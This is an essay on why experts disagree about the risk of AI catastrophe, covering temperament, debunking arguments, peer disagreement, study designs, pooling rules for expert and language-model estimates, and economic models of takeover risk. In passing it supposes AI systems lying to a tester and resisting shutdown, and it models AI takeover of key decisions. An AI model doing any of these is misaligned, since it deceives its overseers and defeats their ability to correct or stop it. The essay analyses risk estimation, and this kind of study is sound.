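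More relevant results will arrive in 2030, when many of the tournament's questions close. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. LEAP's monthly questions should supply many more resolved AI forecasts in the meantime.

### What persistence can show

If a gloomy temperament doubled a person's odds on catastrophe, exchanging evidence would not remove the effect, because the evidence would multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. The effect of a starting probability based on careful study of history would persist for the same reason. The failure to converge is therefore what one would expect whether or not temperament mattered.

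Temperament may contribute to the gap between the worried and sceptical groups, but the gap is so large that something else must account for most of it. At the end of the collaboration, the median worried participant's odds were about 208 times the median sceptic's. If one standard deviation of pessimism doubles the odds, the groups would have to differ by nearly eight standard deviations to produce that gap, which is practically impossible. Even if each standard deviation multiplied the odds by eight, they would have to differ by more than two and a half standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation is more believable, but if it doubled the odds, a factor of 104 would remain unexplained.

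The disagreement may persist because the two sides started from different observations. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both patterns are real, and no rule determines which one applies to advanced AI. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will live safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

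The groups also had different standards of evidence. Worried participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in actual systems. If most people who had carefully studied a theoretical solution to the alignment problem accepted it, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 2% and the median sceptic's would stay the same.

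Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about whether people differ lastingly in how much they trust long theoretical arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever kind of evidence they generally prefer. Another argued that if worried participants trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Showing both worried and skeptical participants a long theoretical argument about an unrelated subject, such as the future of the euro, would help settle the question.

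Distrust can sustain disagreement even when everyone reasons correctly. A sceptic might put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and think there is an even chance that a certain AI researcher is a good judge of risk. She believes a good judge would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if it were coming and 5% of the time if it weren't, while a poor judge would warn of it half the time either way. If the researcher warns of catastrophe, Bayes' rule tells her to raise her estimate only from 0.1% to 0.25%, but to cut her confidence that he is a good judge from 50% to 9%, so his next warning will move her even less.

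People can also disagree because they define words differently or hold different values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of AI "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral. The collaboration gave everyone the same definition of catastrophe and asked for its probability, which should have removed most disagreement about words and values. Participants could still disagree widely about causal questions, such as whether training an AI on human writing will give it human values.

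The collaboration didn't measure optimism or anxiety, but the organisers noticed signs of other personality differences. Sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean they were more conscientious. This may be because most of them were superforecasters, a title people rarely earn without taking care over their forecasts. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group would be more open to new experiences. Berg and colleagues had found that alignment researchers scored above the general population on both openness and conscientiousness, so worry about AI doesn't seem to go with a lack of conscientiousness.

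A future collaboration could learn more about the role of temperament by giving participants an optimism questionnaire before the debate. If temperament affects people's initial views, the scores should predict their first estimates, even among people who start from the same historical or theoretical arguments. If temperament affects how people weigh evidence, pessimists should raise their estimates more than optimists after reading the same warning, and lower them less after the same good news.

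## When a link with temperament is a reason to discount an estimate

Suppose a survey finally gives AI experts an optimism questionnaire, and the pessimists turn out to give higher catastrophe estimates. Many readers would then want to mark the pessimists' estimates down. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pessimism predicts higher estimates.
2. It predicts them because it causes them.
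3. Whether an expert is a pessimist has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
4. We know which way pessimism distorts an estimate, and by how much.
5. So we should correct pessimists' estimates by that amount.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of someone who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that they have a virus that causes this belief. The virus would have produced the belief even if sunlight were harmless, so the belief is no longer a reason to stay indoors. But this doesn't show that sunlight is harmless. Similarly, if someone says 30% only out of dread, that figure isn't evidence about AI, and it isn't a reason to believe 1% either.

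Temperament would seldom fully explain an estimate, so the size of its effect matters. A survey might find that the odds people give for catastrophe double with each standard deviation of dread. We couldn't tell from the survey alone how much of this link dread causes, but the right adjustment depends on it. Suppose a researcher's dread is two standard deviations above average and she estimates the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If dread causes the entire link, removing its effect divides her odds by four, giving 1 to 16, or about 6%. If dread causes half the link (on a logarithmic scale), her odds become 1 to 8, or about 11%. If she became frightened only after working out that the risk was 20%, her estimate needs no adjustment.

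The assumption that a trait has no bearing on the truth is easiest to accept for general pessimism, because an expert's expectations about trains and grant applications are not evidence about what AI will do. Dread of AI itself is harder to dismiss, because it may reflect years of watching systems misbehave. Even an irrelevant trait can improve a person's judgement; nervousness, for example, may lead an engineer to check her work more often.

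### Four causes of the same correlation

Dread can raise an estimate directly, as the affect heuristic predicts. The estimate can also come first, as when a calm researcher spends a month on the arguments, concludes that the risk is 30%, and only then starts sleeping badly. Or the same evidence can produce both the feeling and the estimate. An engineer who watches an AI system lie to its tester may be shaken and, separately, have a reason to think catastrophe more likely.

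Selection can create a correlation between feeling and estimate even if the two are unconnected in every individual. Suppose a hypothetical field has 400 researchers, with 100 in each combination of frightened or calm and high or low estimate. If 40% of the frightened researchers with high estimates reply to a survey, but only 10% of everyone else does, the correlation among the 70 respondents is +0.30. If instead 40% of those who are frightened, give high estimates, or both reply, and 10% of the rest do, the correlation is −0.30.

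The table shows how the four causes differ in what they predict.

| Cause of the correlation | Frighten experts with something unrelated to AI | Lower their estimates with a dry statistical argument | Get answers from the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread raises the estimate | Estimates rise | Dread doesn't change | Correlation remains |
| The estimate causes dread | Estimates don't change | Dread falls | Correlation remains |
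| Evidence causes both | Estimates don't change | Dread doesn't change | Correlation remains, but not among people who have seen the same evidence |
| Selection | Estimates don't change | Dread doesn't change | Correlation disappears |

Several of these causes can operate at once. Fear might raise an estimate, and the higher estimate might deepen the fear. Suppose each extra unit of fear raises the estimate by half a unit, each extra unit of the estimate does the same to fear, and the other influences on the two are independent and equally strong. Fear and the estimate will then correlate at 0.8. Anyone who took 0.8 as the effect of fear, rather than 0.5, would correct the estimates by too much.

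### The symmetry problem

Even if experiments showed that feelings affect experts' estimates, we would still have to decide whose estimates to correct. Suppose a frightened researcher gives odds of 1 to 4 (20%), an enthusiastic colleague gives 1 to 64 (1.5%), and the difference in their feelings explains the whole gap. Both should say 1.5% if the enthusiast's state of mind is the right one for judging AI, 20% if the frightened researcher's is, and 1 to 16 (about 6%) if the best state of mind is halfway between. The correlation between feelings and estimates is the same in all three cases, because it measures how the estimates vary with feelings, not how far they are from the truth.

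Adjusting estimates for how far each expert's feelings about AI differ from the average would keep any distortion that most of the field shares. Most researchers in the University College London survey had a favourable or balanced view of AI, so the average expert may already lean toward enthusiasm. If every AI researcher liked AI equally, liking would have no correlation with their estimates but could still lower all of them.

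Dread may push estimates either up or down. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as a tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Few frightened people want to conclude that everyone will die, so motivated reasoning should lower their estimates, whereas the affect heuristic should raise them. An expert who knows she is a pessimist may also have already lowered her estimate to compensate, in which case discounting it would correct for her pessimism twice.

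### Irrelevant influences on belief

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. His choice of university seemed to have determined what he believed about the distinction, even though it was not evidence for either view.

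Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence irrelevant if it has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences are everywhere, so they can't all be reasons to change one's mind. To show when one is a reason, she describes an experiment in which a woman watches a video, reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell her that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, and that everyone shown the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell her which group she was in.

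The participant should now become less confident. She can't reply that pets really do help and that she was lucky enough to see it, because that relies on the reading of the data that is in doubt. An experimenter who believed in pet therapy could reasonably say the same, because the experimenter knows only that hidden cues could have influenced her, whereas the participant has a 50% chance of having seen them.

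Under Vavova's rule, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or the arguments for it. How far to revise, and in which direction, depends on how the influence on the belief worked, which the person sometimes can't find out.

AI experts are somewhere between the participant and the experimenter. They can read that feelings predict toxicologists' judgements of tiny doses, which gives them some reason to suspect that feelings influence their own estimates. But nobody has measured the effect in AI experts, so they have no figure like the 50% in the email. An AI expert therefore has some reason to be less confident in her estimate, but no reason to lower it rather than raise it.

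Roger White argued in 2010 that the worry about irrelevant influences amounts to a worry about disagreement. He thought Cohen should be troubled because clever people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion. White also considered a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students to disagree with Cohen. Cohen might still worry about what such students would have concluded, but White counted that as disagreement too. His objection has some force for estimates of AI catastrophe, because experts already know that well-informed colleagues give estimates from near zero to near certainty. Learning that temperament explains a little of that spread may not add much doubt.

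Vavova replies that an influence can undermine a belief that nobody disputes, as when a dictator has brainwashed an entire country. A field in which everyone likes AI could have a milder form of the same problem. She also points out that disagreement and evidence of an influence often suggest different mistakes. When two people disagree about a sum, one of them has probably made a simple slip, whereas bias is more likely to produce systematic errors.

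A stricter rule would require people to have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Vavova rejects it because nobody can check all their own faculties without using any of them, so the rule leads to general scepticism. We would have to disregard every catastrophe estimate until the person who made it had shown that temperament played no harmful part in it, whereas Vavova's rule requires the critic to supply evidence that it did.

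### Disagreement between peers

Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish, and each is confident that a different horse won. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that each should think the other just as likely to be right, which he calls the equal weight view. Suppose one friend could reasonably stay 70% confident that he was right. After 100 such disagreements, he would expect to have been right about 70 times and could conclude that he was the better judge without checking any results. That is absurd, so he can't reasonably favour his own judgement in any one race.

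On Elga's view, how much weight to give someone who disagrees with you depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. If a woman knew beforehand that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and would be the mistaken one in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, she should be 80% confident of being right when they disagree on a hot day. Dread of AI could impair judgement in a similar way. But to discount an estimate for that reason, she would need evidence about how dread affects judgement that didn't depend on her own conclusions about AI. A calm sceptic, for example, can't assume that calm people judge AI better just because they agree with him. She would also have to examine her own feelings.

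Finding the other side's estimate ridiculous isn't enough reason to discount it. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the one who got $28 can reasonably trust that answer, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, and each has been right about half the time in past disputes like this, neither has an advantage. Many sceptics would find an estimate of 25% absurd, and many worried researchers would say the same of 0.1%. No dispute about human extinction has been settled in a way that would show whose sense of absurdity is more reliable.

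Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, she doesn't consider Beth an equally good judge of abortion. AI sceptics and worried researchers likewise disagree about robotics, the goals future AI will have and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. By Elga's reasoning, each side can treat the other as a poorer judge without mentioning temperament.

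Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends the principle that, in deciding how much weight to give someone's opinion, people should set aside the reasoning behind their own opinion on the same question. This may make it harder for the two sides to dismiss each other. Beliefs about the goals of future AI are part of the reasoning behind many catastrophe estimates, so experts would have to set those beliefs aside. They could still consider track records. Superforecasters and specialists were similarly accurate in the 2022 tournament, which gives each side some reason to take the other seriously, but not much, since accuracy there barely predicted estimates of long-term risks.

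Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view lets the spread of opinion override what the evidence supports. He thinks the right response depends on both. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one of two equally able people says 20% while the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. The equal weight view would have them split the difference at 50%. On Kelly's view, an expert who had read the evidence about AI correctly would have less reason to compromise than one who had misread it.

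Christensen answers that the person who said 20% does nothing irrational by moving to 50%, because a capable colleague's disagreement is further evidence, even though it is misleading in this case. The person who said 80% has an additional reason to move, because the original evidence never supported 80%. The equal weight view also faces a difficulty unrelated to misread evidence. Weatherson (2013) notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so anyone who does seems bound to become less confident in it.

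Christensen also describes a trial of a drug that impairs people's ability to do algebra without their noticing. A participant with a 50% chance of having taken the drug should distrust his own answer to an algebra problem, but someone outside the trial can ignore the drug and solve the problem. Similarly, evidence that dread distorts an expert's reasoning should matter to the expert and to people who rely on the expert's word. It should matter much less to someone who can assess the argument directly, because the expert's fear doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

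### Motivated reasoning and unfamiliarity

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered a psychological explanation of extinction warnings. Besides describing companies' commercial motives for talking about doom, he said he had seen people make mild statements about danger, receive praise, and become more alarmist. Some then kept going, he said, because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

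Ng may be right about some people, but his letter doesn't establish the premises of the discounting argument. He gives no measurements, and someone who gradually became convinced of a real danger would also make stronger statements over time. If the wish for consistency were powerful, worried people should rarely lower their estimates, but more than half of the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered theirs. The wish may be stronger in people known publicly for their warnings.

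Ng says that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about what policies would do. He also says that he strongly favours the AI community and open-source software. If motives alone were grounds for discounting an opinion, they would also be grounds for discounting his scepticism.

Seth Herd, who studied cognitive biases before turning to alignment research, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that motivated reasoning could bias people toward either optimism or pessimism about AI. Some people want to look forward to a bright future, while others see themselves as willing to face doom. By his reading of the laboratory research, expertise doesn't usually reduce the bias. People rate evidence roughly 8% to 16% more highly when it suits them, and they choose almost twice as many pieces of evidence for their view as against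 it.

Modest preferences like these could add up to a large gap. Suppose someone inclined to worry reads 20 arguments for danger and 10 against, and each argument multiplies or divides their estimated odds of catastrophe by 1.2. The ten extra arguments for danger multiply those odds by about 6.2. Someone who started with the same odds but read the reverse mix would divide them by 6.2, so the first person's odds would end up about 38 times higher.

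If selective reading were the main reason for the gap between sceptics and worried researchers, eight weeks of hearing the other side should have closed much more of it. Biased evaluation could more easily persist through the exchange. Herd describes a 2006 experiment by Taber and Lodge in which the people with the strongest beliefs and most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments against their views, mostly finding fault with them. But longer scrutiny isn't always a sign of bias, because people also examine an argument harder when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

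Critics of the sceptics offer psychological explanations too. In *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, one character doubts the danger because he can't picture a concrete disaster and finds abstract principles unconvincing. Some people may well give low estimates for this reason. But requiring a concrete mechanism can also be a sensible standard of evidence, and knowing that someone requires one doesn't show whether the requirement is reasonable.

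Field favours the charge that sceptics don't know the arguments. Ignorance of good arguments is a legitimate reason to discount an estimate, but the critic still has to show that the arguments are good. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it, and that isn't evidence for astrology.

Unfamiliarity can't explain every low estimate either, since the median sceptic's estimate in the adversarial collaboration barely changed after weeks of debate. Worried researchers can also be accused of unfamiliarity if they have never studied why earlier predictions of technological upheaval failed.

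### Studies that would separate the causes

The most direct test would randomly assign experts to feel more or less dread before they estimated the risk. Field's reading experiment couldn't isolate feeling, because his vivid text and his more technical one made different arguments. A better experiment would give everyone the same facts, such as those of an incident in which an AI system resisted shutdown. One group would read a dry incident report, and another would read the story as told by the frightened engineer on duty. A third would watch a film about a shipwreck and then read the dry report. If the third group gave higher estimates than the first, dread must be able to raise estimates without new evidence about AI.

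Such an experiment would need about 520 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds experts give. Estimates in the 2022 tournament varied so widely that doubling someone's odds would shift their answer by only about 0.17 standard deviations. If researchers already had each expert's estimate from a few months earlier, and the old and new estimates correlated at 0.9, about 100 people per group would be enough. LEAP's panel of 339 experts could fill all three groups at that size.

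A film can't reproduce a temperament, so researchers would also have to follow the same experts for years. They could record each person's optimism, dread, beliefs about AI progress and catastrophe estimate every three months. If dread shapes estimates, it should tend to rise before they do, and if estimates cause dread, it should tend to rise afterwards. But the timing could mislead. If someone raises her estimate in the afternoon and lies awake worrying that night, both changes will appear in the same survey, as they would if a news event had caused both.

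Changes in mood that have nothing to do with AI would help show whether mood or evidence is affecting experts' estimates. Suppose experts who recovered from depression lowered their estimates, while colleagues who had followed the same AI news did not. Mood would then be a more likely cause of the drop than evidence.

Estimates for unrelated hazards, such as asteroids, and unrelated fears, such as fear of flying, can serve as controls. If experts' dread of AI predicts their asteroid estimates as strongly as their AI estimates, the link is probably not specific to AI. If fear of flying predicted AI estimates, neither evidence about AI nor the estimates themselves would plausibly explain the link, because arguments about superintelligence don't make people afraid of flying.

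Selection could still produce that link if anxious people with high estimates were especially likely to reply. To prevent this, researchers could draw 300 names at random from a list of conference authors and pay them enough that nearly all took part. At $500 each, that would cost $150,000. For this purpose, 270 answers from 300 people would be more useful than thousands from a survey that 85% of recipients ignored.

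## Aggregating the estimates for policy

A minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety will probably see a single figure for the risk of catastrophe, combined from many experts' estimates. People usually average the estimates, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses this as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She is partly right, because averaging reduces only the errors that experts make independently, not the ones they share.

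### Independent and shared errors

If 100 people weigh a parcel on 100 cheap kitchen scales, some scales will read high and others low, and the average will be close to the true weight. But if they all share one scale that reads 200 grams too heavy, the average will be too heavy by the same amount, however many people use it.

Most panels of experts fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose each of *n* judges makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

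σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n

As the panel grows, the term on the left shrinks toward zero, but the one on the right approaches ρσ² and stays there. The average of independent judges would have a variance of only σ² divided by their number. Correlated judges are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges count as about 3.3 independent ones. Ten judges count as 2.7, and 10,000 still count as about 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. If the organisers of the 100-person panel could lower the correlation to 0.05 by finding people with more varied backgrounds, the panel would count as about 17 independent judges.

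If cheerful experts underestimate the risk and gloomy ones overestimate it, much of the error will cancel out on a panel that includes both. But most AI researchers like AI, and adding more of them to the panel won't cancel out how this affects the combined estimate.

The answers to a single question show only how far the judges differ from one another, not how large their shared error is. Likewise, 100 readings from the faulty scale would differ by a few grams even though the scale is off by 200. A survey's confidence interval doesn't account for shared error either.

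### A panel of language models

A study of language models shows that agreement can be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

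The models' average has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, half that of the researchers' average, if the models' answers are independent. Kauk concludes that they are unlikely to be independent and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, which include news stories about experts' estimates, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

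Nobody knows how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, the 241 models would count as about 1.2 independent judges. Their average would have a standard error of about 9 points despite the narrow spread of their answers, because that spread would reflect only the small part of the error that the models don't share.

The models' answers don't seem to come from one published figure, since the researchers' median for this question was 5%. The survey's median for extinction through loss of control was 10%, and loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. The match may be a coincidence, because Hinton and many headlines have also used 10%.

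Newer models give more similar estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for later ones. This could mean that developers increasingly use the same data and methods, or that better models are converging on a well-founded answer. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More capable models may assess the risk more accurately, or their estimates may reflect more of what worried people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

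AI researchers also read many of the same texts, so their estimates may share an error even though they vary widely. For example, researchers could all underestimate how hard it is to correct an advanced system and still disagree about when anyone will build one. Their errors may also become more correlated over time if they ask chatbots about the risk before answering surveys, because chatbots are trained on many of the same texts.

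### Choosing a pooling rule

Even if the experts shared no errors, the final figure would depend on who is on the panel and on the pooling rule, the formula that combines their probabilities into one. Suppose a panel of 100 has a worried group who all say 25% and an unworried group who all say 3%. The table compares three pooling rules for different mixes of the two groups.

| Worried and unworried members | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
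|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 5.2% | 3% | 3.8% |
| 49 and 51 | 13.8% | 3% | 9.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 14% | 14% | 9.2% |
| 51 and 49 | 14.2% | 25% | 9.4% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. For two groups of equal size, odds of 1 to 3 (25%) and 3 to 97 (3%) give about 1 to 10, or 9.2%.

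Changing the mix of worried and unworried members from 10 and 90 to 50 and 50 more than doubles both kinds of mean, although no one's estimate has changed. The median stays at the majority group's estimate and jumps when the majority changes. When the groups are equal, any figure between 3% and 25% is a valid median, and 14% is used by convention. Replacing two unworried members with worried ones can therefore move the median from 3% to 25%. Real answers are more spread out, so the jump would be smaller.

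The median also doesn't reflect how worried the minority is, because a few extreme answers barely move it. If the ten worried members in the first row said 90%, the median would still be 3%, while the arithmetic mean would rise to 11.7% and the geometric mean of odds to 5.2%.

The best rule for combining estimates depends partly on why people disagree. If a policymaker thinks one of two groups has the right view of AI but can't tell which, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice. If the right figure is equally likely to be 25% or 3%, the probability of catastrophe is 14%.

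The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if everyone has the same basic view but makes random errors that multiply or divide the odds. Unlike the arithmetic mean of probabilities, it also gives the same answer whether one pools the estimates before or after new evidence that changes everyone's odds by the same factor. For example, if a test result doubles everyone's odds, it doubles the pooled odds too.

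The geometric mean of odds can contradict an estimate that everyone on a panel agrees on. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction before 2050 and 19% for the following 50 years, while another gives 19% and 1%. Both put the total at 20%. Pooling each period separately this way gives 4.6% for each, for a total of 9.3%. The arithmetic mean gives 10% for each period and the agreed total of 20%.

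Answers of zero are another problem, because one zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other answers are. In the AI Impacts survey, some people answered 0% and others 100%, which makes the geometric mean of odds impossible to calculate without altering their answers. The pooled estimate can depend on the replacement value. If one person in 20 answers zero and the other answers pool to 5%, replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives 4.1%, while replacing them with one in a million gives 3.0%.

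In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He warned that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and preferred to emphasise that the risk is probably below 3%. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* thought it far too confident about using geometric means. The reply conceded that there was a reasonable case for simple means too.

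For most policy decisions, the case for simple means is stronger. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3.9%. A government needs that figure to compare the cost of a policy with its expected benefit, even though, as Bates emphasised, the risk is probably low.

### Adjusting the panel

Publishing each group's estimates separately avoids having to choose a mix. There is some precedent for also keeping them separate throughout an analysis. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found that experts' judgements differed and recommends analysing how each set of judgements affects the result, because the differences may reflect distinct schools of thought. This approach suits AI well, because a minister doesn't need to know which group is right if a safety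 measure is worth its cost on both the worried and the unworried group's estimates.

Separate figures are less helpful when the groups' estimates support opposite decisions. They also depend on how the groups are defined, and dividing experts by employer can hide a larger division by speciality, as it may have done in the AI Impacts survey. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of two flame retardants acknowledges that the combination and type of experts almost certainly affected the outcome. The experts also complained that they could express "very low confidence" but could not say that a question was outside their expertise. Adding that option to AI surveys would show how many answers of 5% come from people who would rather not give a number.

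To recruit a balanced panel, which seems fairer than taking whoever volunteers, organisers have to decide what to balance. Inviting equal numbers of worried and unworried people helps ensure that both sides' arguments are heard, but it is a poor way to estimate a probability unless the field itself is evenly split. Inviting a random sample of AI researchers would reproduce the mix in the field, but it would also reproduce any bias in who becomes an AI researcher.

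A statistician could instead adjust the estimates for traits such as optimism. Even if a trait justified correction, the adjustment might change little. If each standard deviation of optimism halved the odds people gave, and the panel were half a standard deviation more optimistic than it should be, the correction would raise a pooled estimate of 5% to 6.9%. An effect of that size would account for only about 3% of the variation in the 2022 tournament's estimates, so most of the disagreement would remain.

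The most developed alternative is to give more weight to people who have shown good judgement in the past. Roger Cooke's Classical Model does this for expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgements about uncertain quantities. Experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. They give a range for each answer, such as one they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

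An expert is well calibrated if her 90% ranges contain the true value for nine out of ten questions. If they contain it for only four, she is probably overconfident and would receive almost no weight, because a result that poor would occur only about once in 7,000 sets of ten questions if her stated probabilities were right. The model also rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't gain influence by answering every question with a range of zero to a billion.

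According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), officials used the Classical Model during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995. The World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from food. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is unknown at the time but will be revealed by later data. Researchers have also used the Classical Model to forecast antibiotic resistance. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that the test questions for such forecasts must closely resemble the questions of interest.

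AI catastrophe has no test questions like that. Organisers could ask about next year's benchmark scores or data-centre spending, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risks.

There is also less evidence that performance weighting works for yes-or-no events. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* notes that the studies favouring it concerned measurable quantities, such as a rate or an amount, rather than the probabilities of events. The method may still be useful for estimating when AI will reach a certain capability, which is one part of estimating the risk of catastrophe.

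### What the choice of panel does to policy

Two economic analyses show when the choice of estimates changes a decision. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for much faster economic growth. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and break the risk into four probabilities:

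- p₁, that transformative AI arrives
- p₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing when it takes over
- p₄, that if its goals are good at first, people can't correct them when they later turn out to be wrong

The overall risk is

p(doom) = p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

The term in square brackets is the risk once AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner choose illustrative values that roughly reproduce well-known estimates. They warn readers not to attribute these values to the people who gave those estimates. The table shows what four of these scenarios imply.

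| Estimate the scenario should match | Chance of takeover | Risk after a takeover | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 19% | 0.38% |
| Elon Musk | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| Dario Amodei | 30% | 65% | 20% |

The overall risk is 40 times higher in the Musk scenario than in the superforecaster one, but the risk after a takeover is the same in both. A government deciding whether to allow a takeover would need to know the risk after one, which a survey of only overall probabilities doesn't provide.

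The risk the planner accepts depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which a takeover raises annual growth to 30% and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the kind of value they prefer, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its results table gives a share of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) At a risk aversion of 1, the limit is 45%, and at 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

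With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would reject a takeover in all four scenarios, even if extinction always came immediately or not at all. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would reject it only in the Amodei scenario. The choice of experts could therefore change the decision only in the second case.

The low limit of 0.28% also depends on an assumption about how good life already is. Judging from the results, the model seems to set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which being alive is no better than extinction. With risk aversion of 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that consumption could ever give them, so faster growth could add almost nothing. If today's consumption were only 47 times that level, the planner would accept a risk of about 9%.

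In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science does more good, by improving health and raising incomes, than harm, by making it easier to design deadly viruses. The report directly compares superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics, and explicitly excludes risks from AI.

If we consider only pandemics that humanity survives, science is well worth funding whether we use superforecasters' or experts' estimates of the death rate. In Clancy's more realistic health model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year using the superforecasters' estimates, and 48 times as much using the experts'.

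For extinction, the choice of whose estimates to use can reverse the conclusion about whether faster science is worthwhile. Clancy calculates that once the dangerous technology exists, the superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 625,000, and the experts' answers one in 4,375, over 140 times higher. Whether faster science is worth that risk depends on the value of humanity's long-run future, which Clancy measures in years of the wellbeing of everyone alive today. On the superforecasters' figures, faster science is worthwhile unless the future is worth more than about 19,000 such years. The experts' figures lower that limit to 95 years.

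The choice of pooling rule can also reverse the conclusion. An equally weighted average of the two yearly risks is about one in 8,700, which puts the limit at roughly 200 to 260 years. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 52,000 and a limit of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 years. A person who values the future at 500 years of present wellbeing would want to slow science down if the risks are averaged, but speed it up if the geometric mean is used.

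Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted those forecasts most accurately put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. This resembles performance weighting, except that participants are scored on predicting other people's opinions instead of on questions with known answers. But people often assume that others think as they do, which makes those with typical views look perceptive. Most superforecasters gave low estimates, so those with low estimates had an advantage in predicting the others' forecasts.

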